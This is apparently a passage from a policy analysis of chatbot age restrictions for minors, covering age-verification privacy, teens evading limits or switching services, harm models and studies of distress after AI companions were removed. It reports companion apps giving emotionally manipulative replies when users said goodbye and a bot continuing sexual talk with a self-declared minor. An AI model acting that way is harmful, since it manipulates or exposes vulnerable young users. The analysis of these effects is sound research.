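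The right balance between wrongly flagging adults and missing minors depends on what the restriction takes away. If OpenAI wrongly flags an adult, they can still ask ChatGPT about tax or cooking, and mainly lose sexual, romantic or violent role-play and some other sensitive content. Adults wrongly flagged by Character.AI lose open-ended chat with the characters, which is the main reason to use the service. Character.AI therefore has more reason to be sure before it restricts someone, or at least to make appeals quick.

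Missing a minor also does more harm as the adult version becomes more permissive. OpenAI had planned to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and its wellbeing advisers warned that minors would find a way to use the feature. The policy for doubtful cases wouldn't have helped much with the 12% miss rate, since it doesn't apply to a minor whom the software confidently takes for an adult. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in March 2026. The Decoder reports that the company wanted to focus on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed.

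A cautious default also sends more adults to the appeal stage. In the invented figures above, the lowest threshold would leave 180,000 adults choosing between a restricted service and a selfie or document check. A company should also weigh those adults' privacy when it sets the threshold.

### The dispute over privacy

When OpenAI first announced its plans for age checks, it called asking adults for identity documents "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. Meetali Jain, the lawyer for families suing Character.AI, told Nolan that the company hadn't explained how its age checks would preserve privacy.

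The privacy objection applies to both age prediction and age verification. Age prediction software examines when people use a chatbot and what they talk about, and people tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend. Adults can avoid this at OpenAI by verifying their age with Persona, if their account offers the option, but they then have to submit an image of their face or a document. Most flagged adults can also keep using the teen version without proving their age, although OpenAI says some accounts may get a separate notice that requires verification by a deadline.

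Companies usually reply that they don't keep the evidence. Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, according to OpenAI, and users may cover the number on their card before photographing it. Quick deletion limits what a thief could take. If 45,000 adults appealed evenly over a year, a verifier that kept each file for a week would hold about 860 people's files at a time. But an intruder who went unnoticed for months could copy many more, and users can't check that the files are deleted. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that face estimation software can produce an estimate without anyone storing the photograph at all.

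A second reply is that an outside company does the checking, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate, never the selfie or the document. This helpfully keeps a person's passport separate from their conversations, but one verifier may handle documents for many services, which makes it a more attractive target for hackers.

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer service contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the photographs to review appeals from users trying to correct or confirm a decision about their age. The breach therefore put at risk the same kind of user whom a chatbot company sends to an outside age verifier.

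A third reply is to reduce what the user has to reveal. A trusted body, such as a government office or a bank, checks the person's age once and puts a signed digital credential on their phone. The phone can then prove to a chatbot that its owner is over 18 without sending a name, a birth date or a picture. With some cryptographic designs, the issuer can't find out where the credential is used, and two services can't tell that they have dealt with the same person. The European Commission released a prototype app for such proofs in July 2025.

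This method answers most of the objection to sending documents to a chatbot company or its contractor. Somebody still has to check a document or an existing record first, so the method does little for adults who have neither. An adult can also unlock the phone and hand it to a child, which is harder to detect when the proof reveals nothing about its owner.

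## How many restricted users get round the limit or move to another service?

A fifteen-year-old who loses open-ended chat on Character.AI may pose as an adult to keep it (circumvention), switch to another chatbot (displacement), or go without. Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate of circumvention or displacement for any AI service. The direct evidence consists of tests with fictional teenagers, interviews with developers, and surveys on other questions. Better numbers exist for social media and pornography, though neither is a close match for a chatbot.

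### What would measure each

A test account can show that a false age works, but not how many teenagers use one. To measure that rate, researchers would need to check how many teenagers in a group whose real ages they know can still use the restricted feature. The company could learn part of this from its own records, for example by counting restricted accounts that stop being used just before a new "adult" account appears on the same phone. That count would miss every teenager who gave an adult's birth date from the start.

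Movement to other services is harder to measure because no single company has data on both the service a user leaves and the one they join. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers across apps, before and after the restriction, and compare them with people who kept access, such as 18- and 19-year-olds. Kreitmeir and Raschky made the same kind of comparison between programmers in Italy and in neighbouring countries. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025), a study of companion chatbots in Britain, recommended collecting long-term data on how people's use changes.

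### Do false ages still work?

*ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's risk assessment of the product of that name, reports that testers posing as young adolescents could still avoid the teen version as recently as September 2026. They registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, during and outside school hours. The prompts mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing a parent's permission. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies. OpenAI had asked for an age at sign-up but never for proof.

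This test is the best direct evidence on any of the restrictions on minors, because it used a current product and OpenAI had a chance to correct factual errors before publication. But it was small, with testers working from one part of California for a week. OpenAI's software also considers how long an account has existed, so a new one may be harder to judge.

Even so, the result fits poorly with the reported figure that 12% of minors are mistaken for adults. If each account had an independent 12% chance of escaping detection, all three would escape about once in 580 attempts. The accounts weren't independent, since people on the same team wrote the prompts. But detection may well be worse, or at least much slower, for new accounts with an adult's birth date than for minors in general.

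In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or check ages more strictly before giving anyone access. Fowler belongs to the institute that ran the test, so the article is not separate evidence.

Some chatbots don't require an account, so the provider has no birth date or history to examine. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity without an account in December 2025 and January 2026. In 720 of its 1,050 experiments, a script posed as a child aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, with spelling typical of that age. The script stated an age or school year, or gave hints such as a favourite television show, and then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age.

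When the script had stated the child's age or school year, the chatbots correctly identified the user as under 13 in 93% of checks in short sessions and 99% in longer ones. They did so in 19% of checks after a single hint and 42% after six. No chatbot ended a session or blocked a child it had identified as under 13, although all five companies' policies barred children under 13, except on supervised Google accounts. In two of the 720 experiments, a chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult.

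The study is well designed for its question. But it tested a rule about younger children, mostly before OpenAI introduced age prediction, and provides little evidence of how many teenagers evade a restriction on their accounts. It does show that a company can restrict accounts carefully and still leave another way in, as X and xAI did with Grok's app and website.

There is even less evidence for Meta. The audit covered Meta's general assistant, not the AI characters that teenagers lost access to, and no published test seems to have checked whether a teenager whose account lists an adult's birth date can still reach those characters.

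The tests of Character.AI are mostly too old to settle the matter:

- Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators* describes an earlier limit on certain characters. The limit held on accounts registered to users aged 14, 16 and 17, but an account registered to an adult could open all of them. The block therefore worked as designed, and its success depended on the age the user had typed.
- Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommended in April of that year that minors stay off companion apps. The underlying tests had found age gates easy to get round, along with Character.AI's teen guardrails, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests’*.
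- A guide on Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, says that Character.AI doesn't verify ages and that users can easily enter a false one. The guide describes the ban on open-ended chat as still in preparation, so it may not reflect the software the company introduced with the ban.

The Family Online Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with a simulated teen account in November 2025, nine months before OpenAI launched the teen version. It found weaknesses in age assurance and delays in enforcement, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. In a separate commentary, Common Sense Media said the public still doesn't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

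### Where Character.AI's teenagers went

Some restricted users moved to smaller sites. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives after the Character.AI ban, and developers advertising their own chatbots in reply. Dennis Colley, who launched HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise" on people leaving Character.AI. He put his core users at "16 to 25, give or take".

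Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, said users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". He got his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and says the platform now has 100,000. Another site, Seewa AI, had nearly 400 users.

These accounts are good evidence that some users moved to other services, because the developers had little reason to admit to recruiting such young users, but they are poor evidence of how many moved. Luong thought his users were "on the younger side" but didn't collect their ages, and some may have arrived before the ban or for other reasons. Even if all 100,000 were American minors from Character.AI, they would equal less than 5% of the 2.1 million American minors' accounts that state attorneys general counted in the company's data. But there are dozens of such sites, and some of Character.AI's direct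 competitors are far larger.

Surfshark, a VPN company, put monthly visits from search engines at 6.4 million for Character.AI and 6.2 million for PolyBuzz, a rival companion service. A service that size could have absorbed many of the teenagers, but the figures cover all ages at one point in time, so they don't show whether PolyBuzz grew after the ban. They also leave out people who open an app or type in the address. That omission matters a great deal, because Jones's *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* cites about 184 million monthly website visits to Character.AI, also across all ages, around the time of the cut-off.

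Researchers could have learned more from surveys than they did. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 shortly before the ban and found that 64% used chatbots. According to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*, 59% of them used ChatGPT, 20% used Meta AI and 9% used Character.AI. A sample of that size estimates a 9% share to within roughly two percentage points, so a second survey could detect a fall from that baseline to, say, 4%. It would have to measure open-ended chat specifically, since teenagers may still use Character.AI for Stories.

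Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, four months after the ban. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, and no companion app was among the leading answers. Companion apps may still have kept their young users, because a teenager may do homework with ChatGPT every day and talk to a character at weekends. The survey was the first in its series, so there is no earlier round to compare it with.

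*What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) collected Reddit posts from January 2023 to July 2026 about young people's use of AI companions. Of the 996 posts in teenagers' forums that named a platform, 62% mentioned Character.AI, 28% ChatGPT, 2.6% Janitor AI and 2% PolyBuzz. In parents' forums, PolyBuzz came up in 7 of 62 such posts, often because a parent had just found it on a child's phone. The published figures combine posts from before and after the ban, so they don't show whether the mix changed. Berkane and colleagues plan to release the post identifiers, which would let someone split the posts by date, though a change in what people discuss may not match a change in what they use.

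The harm from moving to another service depends on the service. On the platforms it reviewed, the Bureau found characters that promised incestuous love or sought a "perfect suicide partner", often with only a tickbox to check age. OpenCharacter let users connect models without safety guardrails. Seewa's owner could read chats that the site described as encrypted. A teenager who moved from Character.AI's filtered characters to one of these sites may well be worse off, while one who moved to ChatGPT for Teens may be better off.

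The large companion apps were similar on at least one measure, their use of emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes across six of the apps, including Character.AI and PolyBuzz, and found that 37.4% got emotionally manipulative replies.

### Social media and pornography

Australia's ban on social media for under-16s took effect in December 2025 (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*). In January 2026 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they had identified as belonging to under-16s. Australia has around two million people aged 10 to 15, so many children must have had several accounts, and some of the accounts may have been dormant. A child who lost three accounts and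 kept a fourth would add three to the total, so the total can't be used to work out what share of children got round the ban.

Australia's law also covers the major social networks together, whereas Character.AI's ban left its competitors open. Teenagers use social networks largely because their friends do, so an obscure app is a poor substitute for Instagram. A companion chatbot is usable even if none of the user's friends are on it. Restricted users are therefore likely to find it easier to switch chatbots than to switch social networks.

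Britain began requiring pornography sites to check ages in July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated in *Online Nation 2025* that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the checks to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. About a third of the increase remained by then. Italians' interest in VPNs had also surged after OpenAI's geoblock, but it faded within days.

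These figures count people of all ages who used VPNs for any reason, and many were probably adults who didn't want to show their face or a document. VPN use also makes it hard to judge how well the checks worked. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, said its British traffic had fallen by 77%, but some of the missing visitors may have returned through VPNs.

The British case may be a poor guide to Character.AI or ChatGPT. A VPN gets round a limit only if the limit depends on the user's country. Character.AI applies its age limit worldwide and ties it to the account, so a restricted teenager who used a VPN would still be restricted.

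The best-designed study is David Lang and colleagues' *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), which covers American states that require pornography sites to verify users' ages. They compared Google searches in those states with synthetic controls built from states without such a law. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick flattering results. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

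The first two percentages don't cancel out, because the sites started from different levels. Lang and colleagues thought total use had probably fallen, and that people had adapted mainly by going to sites that didn't check. If the same holds for chatbots, users moving to other services may matter more than users getting round the checks, though most discussion of age checks concentrates on getting round them.

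The search data call for caution because a search doesn't always lead to a visit, and most of the searches presumably came from adults. In most of these states Pornhub blocked everyone instead of checking ages, so adults who searched for another site were responding to a complete block. Pornography sites are also easier to substitute for one another than companion chatbots, which may hold months of conversation that a user can't transfer. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) studied 4,172 users in Character.AI's official Discord community and found that 59% made their own characters. Rebuilding a character elsewhere takes some effort, which might keep a few users from moving and lead others to get round the restriction instead.

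### A model of the remaining harm

A simple model combines these possibilities. Let the harm to minors without any restriction equal 1. Of the minors the restriction is meant to cover, a share *m* never lose access because the company misses them. Of those it catches, a share *c* get back in and a share *s* move to another service, where the harm is *k* times what it was on the original. The rest stop. Then:

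remaining harm = *m* + (1 − *m*) × (*c* + *s* × *k*)

A teenager who gave a false age from the start and was never caught counts toward *m*, and one who lost access and returned counts toward *c*. The table applies the formula to 1,000 minors who would each suffer one unit of harm without the restriction, assuming *m* = 0.1, *c* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.4. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured any of them for a companion chatbot.

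| What happens to the minor | Number | Harm if *k* = 0.3 | Harm if *k* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company misses them | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Loses access and gets back in | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Moves to another service | 360 | 108 | 432 |
| Stops | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 388 | 712 |

Harm falls by 61% if the substitute is much safer than the original, and by 29% if it is slightly worse. So a restriction can reduce harm even when the users who switch end up on a worse service, because others stop altogether.

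The restriction increases total harm when *k* exceeds (1 − *c*) ÷ *s*, which is 2 with these inputs. This threshold doesn't depend on the share of minors the company misses, but better detection makes the restriction's effect larger, whether good or bad. With *k* = 3, for example, total harm would be 36% higher than with no restriction, and 40% higher if the company identified every minor.

A value of 2 is less extreme than it may sound, because *k* is an average over everyone who moves. If three-quarters of them go to a service with *k* = 0.3 and a quarter go to one with *k* = 4, the average is about 1.2. A few very dangerous sites can undo much of the benefit even if most teenagers choose safer ones.

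The model also shows that closing loopholes can increase harm if the users kept out move to a more harmful service. Suppose the company halves *c* to 0.1 and the users it newly keeps out all move elsewhere, raising *s* to 0.5. Remaining harm rises slightly, from 0.712 to 0.73, if *k* = 1.2, but falls from 0.388 to 0.325 if *k* = 0.3. Closing loopholes is therefore more useful when the alternative services are safer.

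The model assumes that all minors are equally at risk and that those who move use the new service as much as the old one. It counts no harm from losing access itself. It also assumes that anyone who stays with the restricted product is safe, which is doubtful for a narrowed version such as ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media ran 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, although the share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The model could include a term for the harm that remains among users who stay.

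### Casual and determined users

Defenders of age limits often reply that a limit doesn't have to stop everyone. Fazlullah and colleagues point out that bouncers still check IDs even though people under 21 have always got into bars with fake ones. On this view, most teenagers are casual users who will drop a chatbot if using it becomes a nuisance, so it would be a mistake to judge the limit by the few who persist.

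In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 80% of children who used AI said that going without it for a month would be "not too hard" or "not at all hard", which suggests that many would not try to get round a limit. A restriction can also stop habits from forming. A 13-year-old who has never had a companion chatbot has no character to miss and less reason to look for a way in. The benefit may therefore grow as new children reach the age at which their older siblings started.

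However, a barrier deters users only if getting round it takes some effort. Fazlullah and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which 68% of children under 13 said they used apps or social media rated for teenagers. A reminder may deter users even less than an age rating. When testers asked ChatGPT for Teens to complete homework with its tutoring mode off, a message steering them towards that mode appeared in 91% of runs, and the chatbot then completed the assignment every time. The testers were looking for weaknesses, though, and a real student might sometimes switch to the tutoring mode.

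The friction argument is weaker if a small number of heavy users suffer most of the harm. In the same survey, 42% of children who used AI every day said a month without it would be hard, about twice the share among all users. Half of the highly engaged Character.AI users whom Blake and colleagues studied were aged 13 to 17, so the heavy users included many of the people the ban was meant to cover. Restricting a hosted service also does not affect chatbots that users build themselves. Cristina López G, a former analyst at the research company Graphika, told the Bureau that some users teach each other to build chatbots without any safeguards.

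Suppose that 900 of 1,000 minors are casual users who each suffer one unit of harm, and the other 100 are heavy users who each suffer nine. If a restriction makes 80% of the casual users and 20% of the heavy users stop, while the rest carry on as before, it stops 74% of the users but prevents only half the harm. A company that reported only the number of accounts it had restricted would make its policy look better than it was. Comparing known minors' hours of use before and after the change would be less misleading, and would show whether the heaviest users had stopped.

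## Does losing the feature help or harm the people cut off?

In the model of remaining harm, a teenager who loses a companion chatbot and replaces it with nothing counts as a complete success, but the loss itself may affect her. She might sleep more and see more of her friends, or she might grieve as if a person had died, and quite possibly both. No published study appears to have followed the minors whom Character.AI or Meta cut off. The nearest evidence comes from Reddit posts and a randomised trial of adults who mostly used AI for work.

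### Thirty disruptions of AI companions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what people wrote after a company changed or removed an AI companion. It lists 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors, Replika's removal of erotic role-play, OpenAI's withdrawal of the model GPT-4o and the closure of the companion app Soulmate. Half of the changes had a safety or regulatory motive. Most of the others were commercial, as when the maker of a children's robot ran out of funding.

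The researchers gave each event a high or low score on four risk factors:

- The change removed or sharply restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship, such as a particular model or kind of conversation.
- It directly affected an especially vulnerable group, such as minors.
- The company didn't adequately explain the change beforehand.
- The company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or a list of mental health services.

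Nineteen of the events had a clear start date and enough discussion to analyse. For these, Do and colleagues collected 7,096,739 posts and comments from 44 subreddits, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software judged whether each one expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later data depart from it:

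expected level on a given day = baseline + earlier trend + movement in control communities + jump at the disruption + change in trend × days since the disruption

The control communities were subreddits about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, where a general shift in mood on Reddit would also appear. For an average event, the table gives the jump in the odds that a post expressed each kind of distress. The last two columns show how much larger the jump was when a risk factor was present.

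| Distress expressed | Average event | Extra if the change cut off part of the relationship | Extra if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | No clear difference |
| Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | +45.6% | No clear difference |
| Depression | No clear change | +9.7% | +7.7% |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35.2% | +49.2% |

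These are relative changes, and the underlying shares may be small. If 1% of posts expressed suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% rise in the odds would take the share to about 1.1%. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the average rise of 11.5% runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise, and the interval for the extra 45.6% runs from 10% to 91%. Some of the findings have intervals that include zero because Do and colleagues kept a set of results in which they expected no more than 5% to point in the wrong direction.

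Much of the extra distress faded quickly. When companies gave no practical help, loneliness jumped further but then fell by an extra 3.8% a day, which would close the gap in about ten days. By the same calculation, cutting off part of a relationship raised depression for about a week and stress for about twelve days. The researchers found no clear decline in suicidal thoughts within the two weeks. Contrary to the general pattern, the language of grief was more positive after events that cut off part of the relationship.

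Narrowing a feature instead of removing it may not spare users from loss. Five of the 30 events restricted what people could discuss or role-play while leaving the companion available, and the researchers judged that all five cut off part of the relationship. One of them was Character.AI's earlier teen version, which limited romance. To users who came mainly for romance, those limits may have felt much like a ban.

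The study gives no separate estimate for any event, so it can't show how distressing the Character.AI ban was. Such an estimate would be hard to interpret, because adults who kept their access post in the same subreddits as the teenagers who lost it. Do and colleagues found no clear sign that events affecting vulnerable groups were worse, but only nine of the 30 events affected such groups, too few to conclude that minors cope as well as adults.

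### How much the posts can show

The rules for including events probably inflate the average. Terminations and complete losses of access qualified automatically, but other events qualified only if users had reacted badly in public, so the list omits milder changes that nobody minded. This matters less for the comparison between severe and mild changes, because the omission would tend to make mild changes look worse and the gap look smaller.

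A rise in distressed posts may also reflect a change in who is posting. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from January and February 2023, when Replika removed erotic role-play after the Italian order. Posts rose from about 93 a day to 374. Users who hadn't noticed the removal had little reason to join in, so the later posts came disproportionately from people who were upset.

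Some of that distress was serious. Replika had given no warning, and companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. De Freitas and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I feel alone" and found that posts with signs of mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13%) to 63 (0.65%). The share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month. There was no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so the removal probably caused the change.

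However, software is a rough way to find distress. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad, and 65 explicitly expressed sadness. They checked another 100 for serious effects such as depression, and 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle, while 32 linked it to the changes in Replika. Much of the anger was about money. After the removal, 321 posts mentioned refunds, about five times as many as showed signs of mental health problems.

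The software used by Do and colleagues can make similar errors. It was about 90% accurate in earlier tests, but it was trained to recognise suicidal thoughts using posts from a subreddit for people in crisis. Someone who writes that a chatbot has died, and that life feels empty without it, may use many of the same words without being in danger. A post can't establish a diagnosis, and the study didn't follow individuals to see what happened to them.

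The study gives each event a single start date, which is another problem when a company announces a restriction in advance. Character.AI announced its ban nearly four weeks before it took effect. If the analysis started at the cut-off, it would treat any distress during those weeks as part of the normal baseline.

Measuring distress over two weeks, however accurately, couldn't show whether people were better off with the chatbot. Smokers often feel worse in the first two weeks after quitting, even though quitting is better for them. The posts are good evidence that some attached users suffer when a company takes a companion away, but weak evidence of how many do or for how long.

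### Two weeks without AI assistants

The best evidence that losing AI can help comes from an experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services during the assigned period.

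Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect that would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also interacted with more people in person. Their time spent socialising didn't rise significantly on average, but the gap in socialising time between the groups widened over time.

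Some participants said they had asked other people for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. These small requests may explain part of the fall in loneliness. Mood, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

The randomisation makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any count of Reddit posts, but the trial has weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but adjusting for this gave similar results. The researchers planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more. When a study finds an effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, and the result only just reaches significance, the true effect is often smaller still.

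The trial provides little evidence about how losing a chatbot affects a fifteen-year-old who is attached to a character. Of the participants, 84.4% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so most of them lost a convenience. An adult can get a recipe from her sister instead, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot because nobody else listens may have no one else to turn to.

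The participants also had to agree to go without AI for $40 a week to qualify, and anyone deeply attached to a chatbot would probably have refused. They knew the loss would last at most two weeks. The extension blocked multiple AI services at once, whereas a teenager who loses Character.AI can open another companion app the same evening.

Attached teenagers would not necessarily fare worse. If a chatbot has taken the place of friends, losing it could free far more time to spend with people than losing a work tool does. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, though not among those who used it more each day. They also found that people's sense of competence and control over their lives improved, but only at the follow-up. If benefits for teenagers were similarly slow, Do and colleagues would have recorded the distress but missed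 the improvement in their two-week window.

### What teenagers describe losing

Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that their software had classified as likely to be by teenagers, some of which discussed restrictions on minors. One user said that many teenagers used companion apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments, and not mainly for sexual content. Another wanted sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. A third had relied on an app to manage their mental health and could no longer use it because they were a minor.

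These users wanted narrower protection than a ban, time to adjust, and something to use instead. Their posts describe some of what a ban removes. One teenager said that rehearsing romantic conversations had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another had tried different pronouns in a chat before trying them with anyone else. Berkane and colleagues also found that teenagers mentioned benefits more often than parents did, and that the benefit they mentioned most was emotional support. In one account, a user realised with a chatbot's help that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault.

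Much of the case for cutting teenagers off also comes from Namvarpour and colleagues' collection. One user was on a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another kept choosing the chatbot over revising for upcoming exams. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which they knew wasn't real. A block on sexual material would have prevented none of this. It might not have stopped the sexual material either, since one user reported that a bot continued with sexual language after they had said they were underage.

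In one account, a user woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. This suggests that a sudden ban could be dangerous for such a person, but also that the person had become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot. Each further month of use might have made losing it harder.

The posts can't show which experience is more common. The researchers searched for terms linked to attachment, distress and overuse, and told their software to favour passages about dependence, so the collection probably overstates how often companions cause trouble. Teenagers who lost a chatbot and soon forgot it are also unlikely to have posted about it.

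### Gradual removal or a quick end

Jodi Halpern, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, supported the Character.AI ban but warned shortly before the cut-off that it could put some children at risk of self-harm or suicide. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, she worried that children might feel as though a best friend or boyfriend had just died, while their parents had no idea the relationship existed. She asked California's health department to tell parents to watch for signs of trouble in the following weeks. The department didn't answer KQED's questions about whether it would.

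Halpern said that at least some suicidal behaviour had followed an abrupt loss. KQED described one such case, that of Sewell Setzer, whose mother had taken away his phone after he misbehaved at school. He became despondent, which she interpreted after his death as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. A single case can't establish what caused his death. Setzer's case also did more than any other to persuade people that the chatbots themselves were dangerous.

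A spokesperson told KQED that Character.AI had offered lists of mental health resources and other online forums for teenagers, in addition to giving notice and capping daily chat time. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the time limits were better than stopping "cold turkey" but thought a slower reduction would be safer. He also wanted the company to connect distressed children with clinicians and teach parents how to recognise dependence.

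Advance notice, a gradual reduction and practical help are different measures, and the evidence for each is thin. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended. The difference was larger among people who were more attached. But losing an AI in an experiment is much less serious than losing a companion after months of daily conversation. In the Reddit data, poor communication made no clear difference to the initial jump in distress. Depression then rose by an extra 1.4% a day, which would add up to about 21% after two weeks, though the interval for that estimate includes zero.

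The evidence for practical help is somewhat better, because loneliness and depression rose more in events without it. But companies that offer help may also handle a change better in other ways, which could explain the difference. Gradual reduction seems to have no direct test, since no study has compared teenagers whose chat time was reduced over several weeks with teenagers who lost it in a day.

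Whether the loss seems final may also matter. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analysed posts from five subreddits about AI companions. They called Character.AI's ban much needed but reported that several users had experienced it as "absolute hell". People who chose to end the relationship showed more closure. Those who thought a change might be reversed got stuck in repeated attempts to fix their companion. Meta's pause has no end date, so it could encourage users to keep waiting for a reversal.

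In an experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. When the update made the companion cold, expected mourning averaged 50.6 on a 100-point scale, or 39.0 if users could switch back to the old version. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because being able to restore a companion is very different from hoping that a company will restore it. A safety restriction can't let users switch back, since they would then no longer be restricted. The company can at least avoid encouraging false hope by saying clearly whether the feature is coming back.

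The objection to gradual removal is that it keeps children on a product the company has already judged unsuitable for them. Notice also gives a teenager time to open an account with a false age or choose a rival service. Whether a slower end is worth it depends on the size of two harms. Let *L* be the harm of an abrupt loss, *r* the share of it that gradual removal prevents, and *h* the harm from a week of normal use. If the process takes *T* weeks and average use in that time is a fraction *u* of normal, gradual removal does less harm overall when:

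*r* × *L* > *h* × *u* × *T*

Suppose that four weeks at half the normal use would prevent half the harm of an abrupt loss. Gradual removal is then better if a week of normal use does less than a quarter as much harm as the abrupt loss would. Nobody has measured *L*, *r* or *h* for teenagers, so even if Halpern and Torney are right about the distress, they could be wrong about the schedule. The formula also assumes that all harms can be added together, which is hard to accept when one possible harm is death.

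A company could make the choice easier by treating users differently. It could cut off new and occasional users at once, since they have little to grieve for, and reserve the slower schedule for heavy users. It could also remove the riskiest characters on the first day, which would lower *h* during the phase-out. The choice would still be hard for heavy users, who probably have the most to lose from both an abrupt end and further use.

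### A study that could settle it

A company planning such a restriction could randomly assign minors to lose access at once, over four weeks, or over four weeks with help from a counsellor. All of them would lose the feature within four weeks, so the trial would not delay the restriction for long. It would show which way of removing the feature works best. To test whether removal helps at all, the company would have to let some minors keep the feature for longer, perhaps three months. That is harder to justify if the company believes the product is dangerous, but if it had to restrict accounts in stages anyway, a lottery would be a fair way to set the order.

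Independent researchers would need to follow the teenagers for six months to a year. They should measure depression and loneliness with standard questionnaires, and record sleep, school attendance, time with friends and hospital visits for self-harm. They would also have to track use of other chatbots. They should plan in advance to report results for heavy users separately, because an average benefit could hide serious harm to a few.

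The trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, the effect on loneliness in Zhao and colleagues' trial. If 1% of one group and 1.5% of the other went to hospital for self-harm, it would need about 7,700 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Character.AI had many times more young users than either trial size would require.

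Researchers could still learn something from the ban without a trial. Users a month short of 18 lost open-ended chat while those a month past 18 kept it, and the two groups should otherwise be almost identical. Comparing them would show how the loss affected 17-year-olds, at least until they turned 18, but not how it affected 13-year-olds. Character.AI also cut off American minors before those in other countries, which allows a second comparison over a shorter period. Both comparisons depend on the company's records of minors, and it is unclear what will happen to those records after the planned sale.

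## What restrictions can regulators and courts impose?

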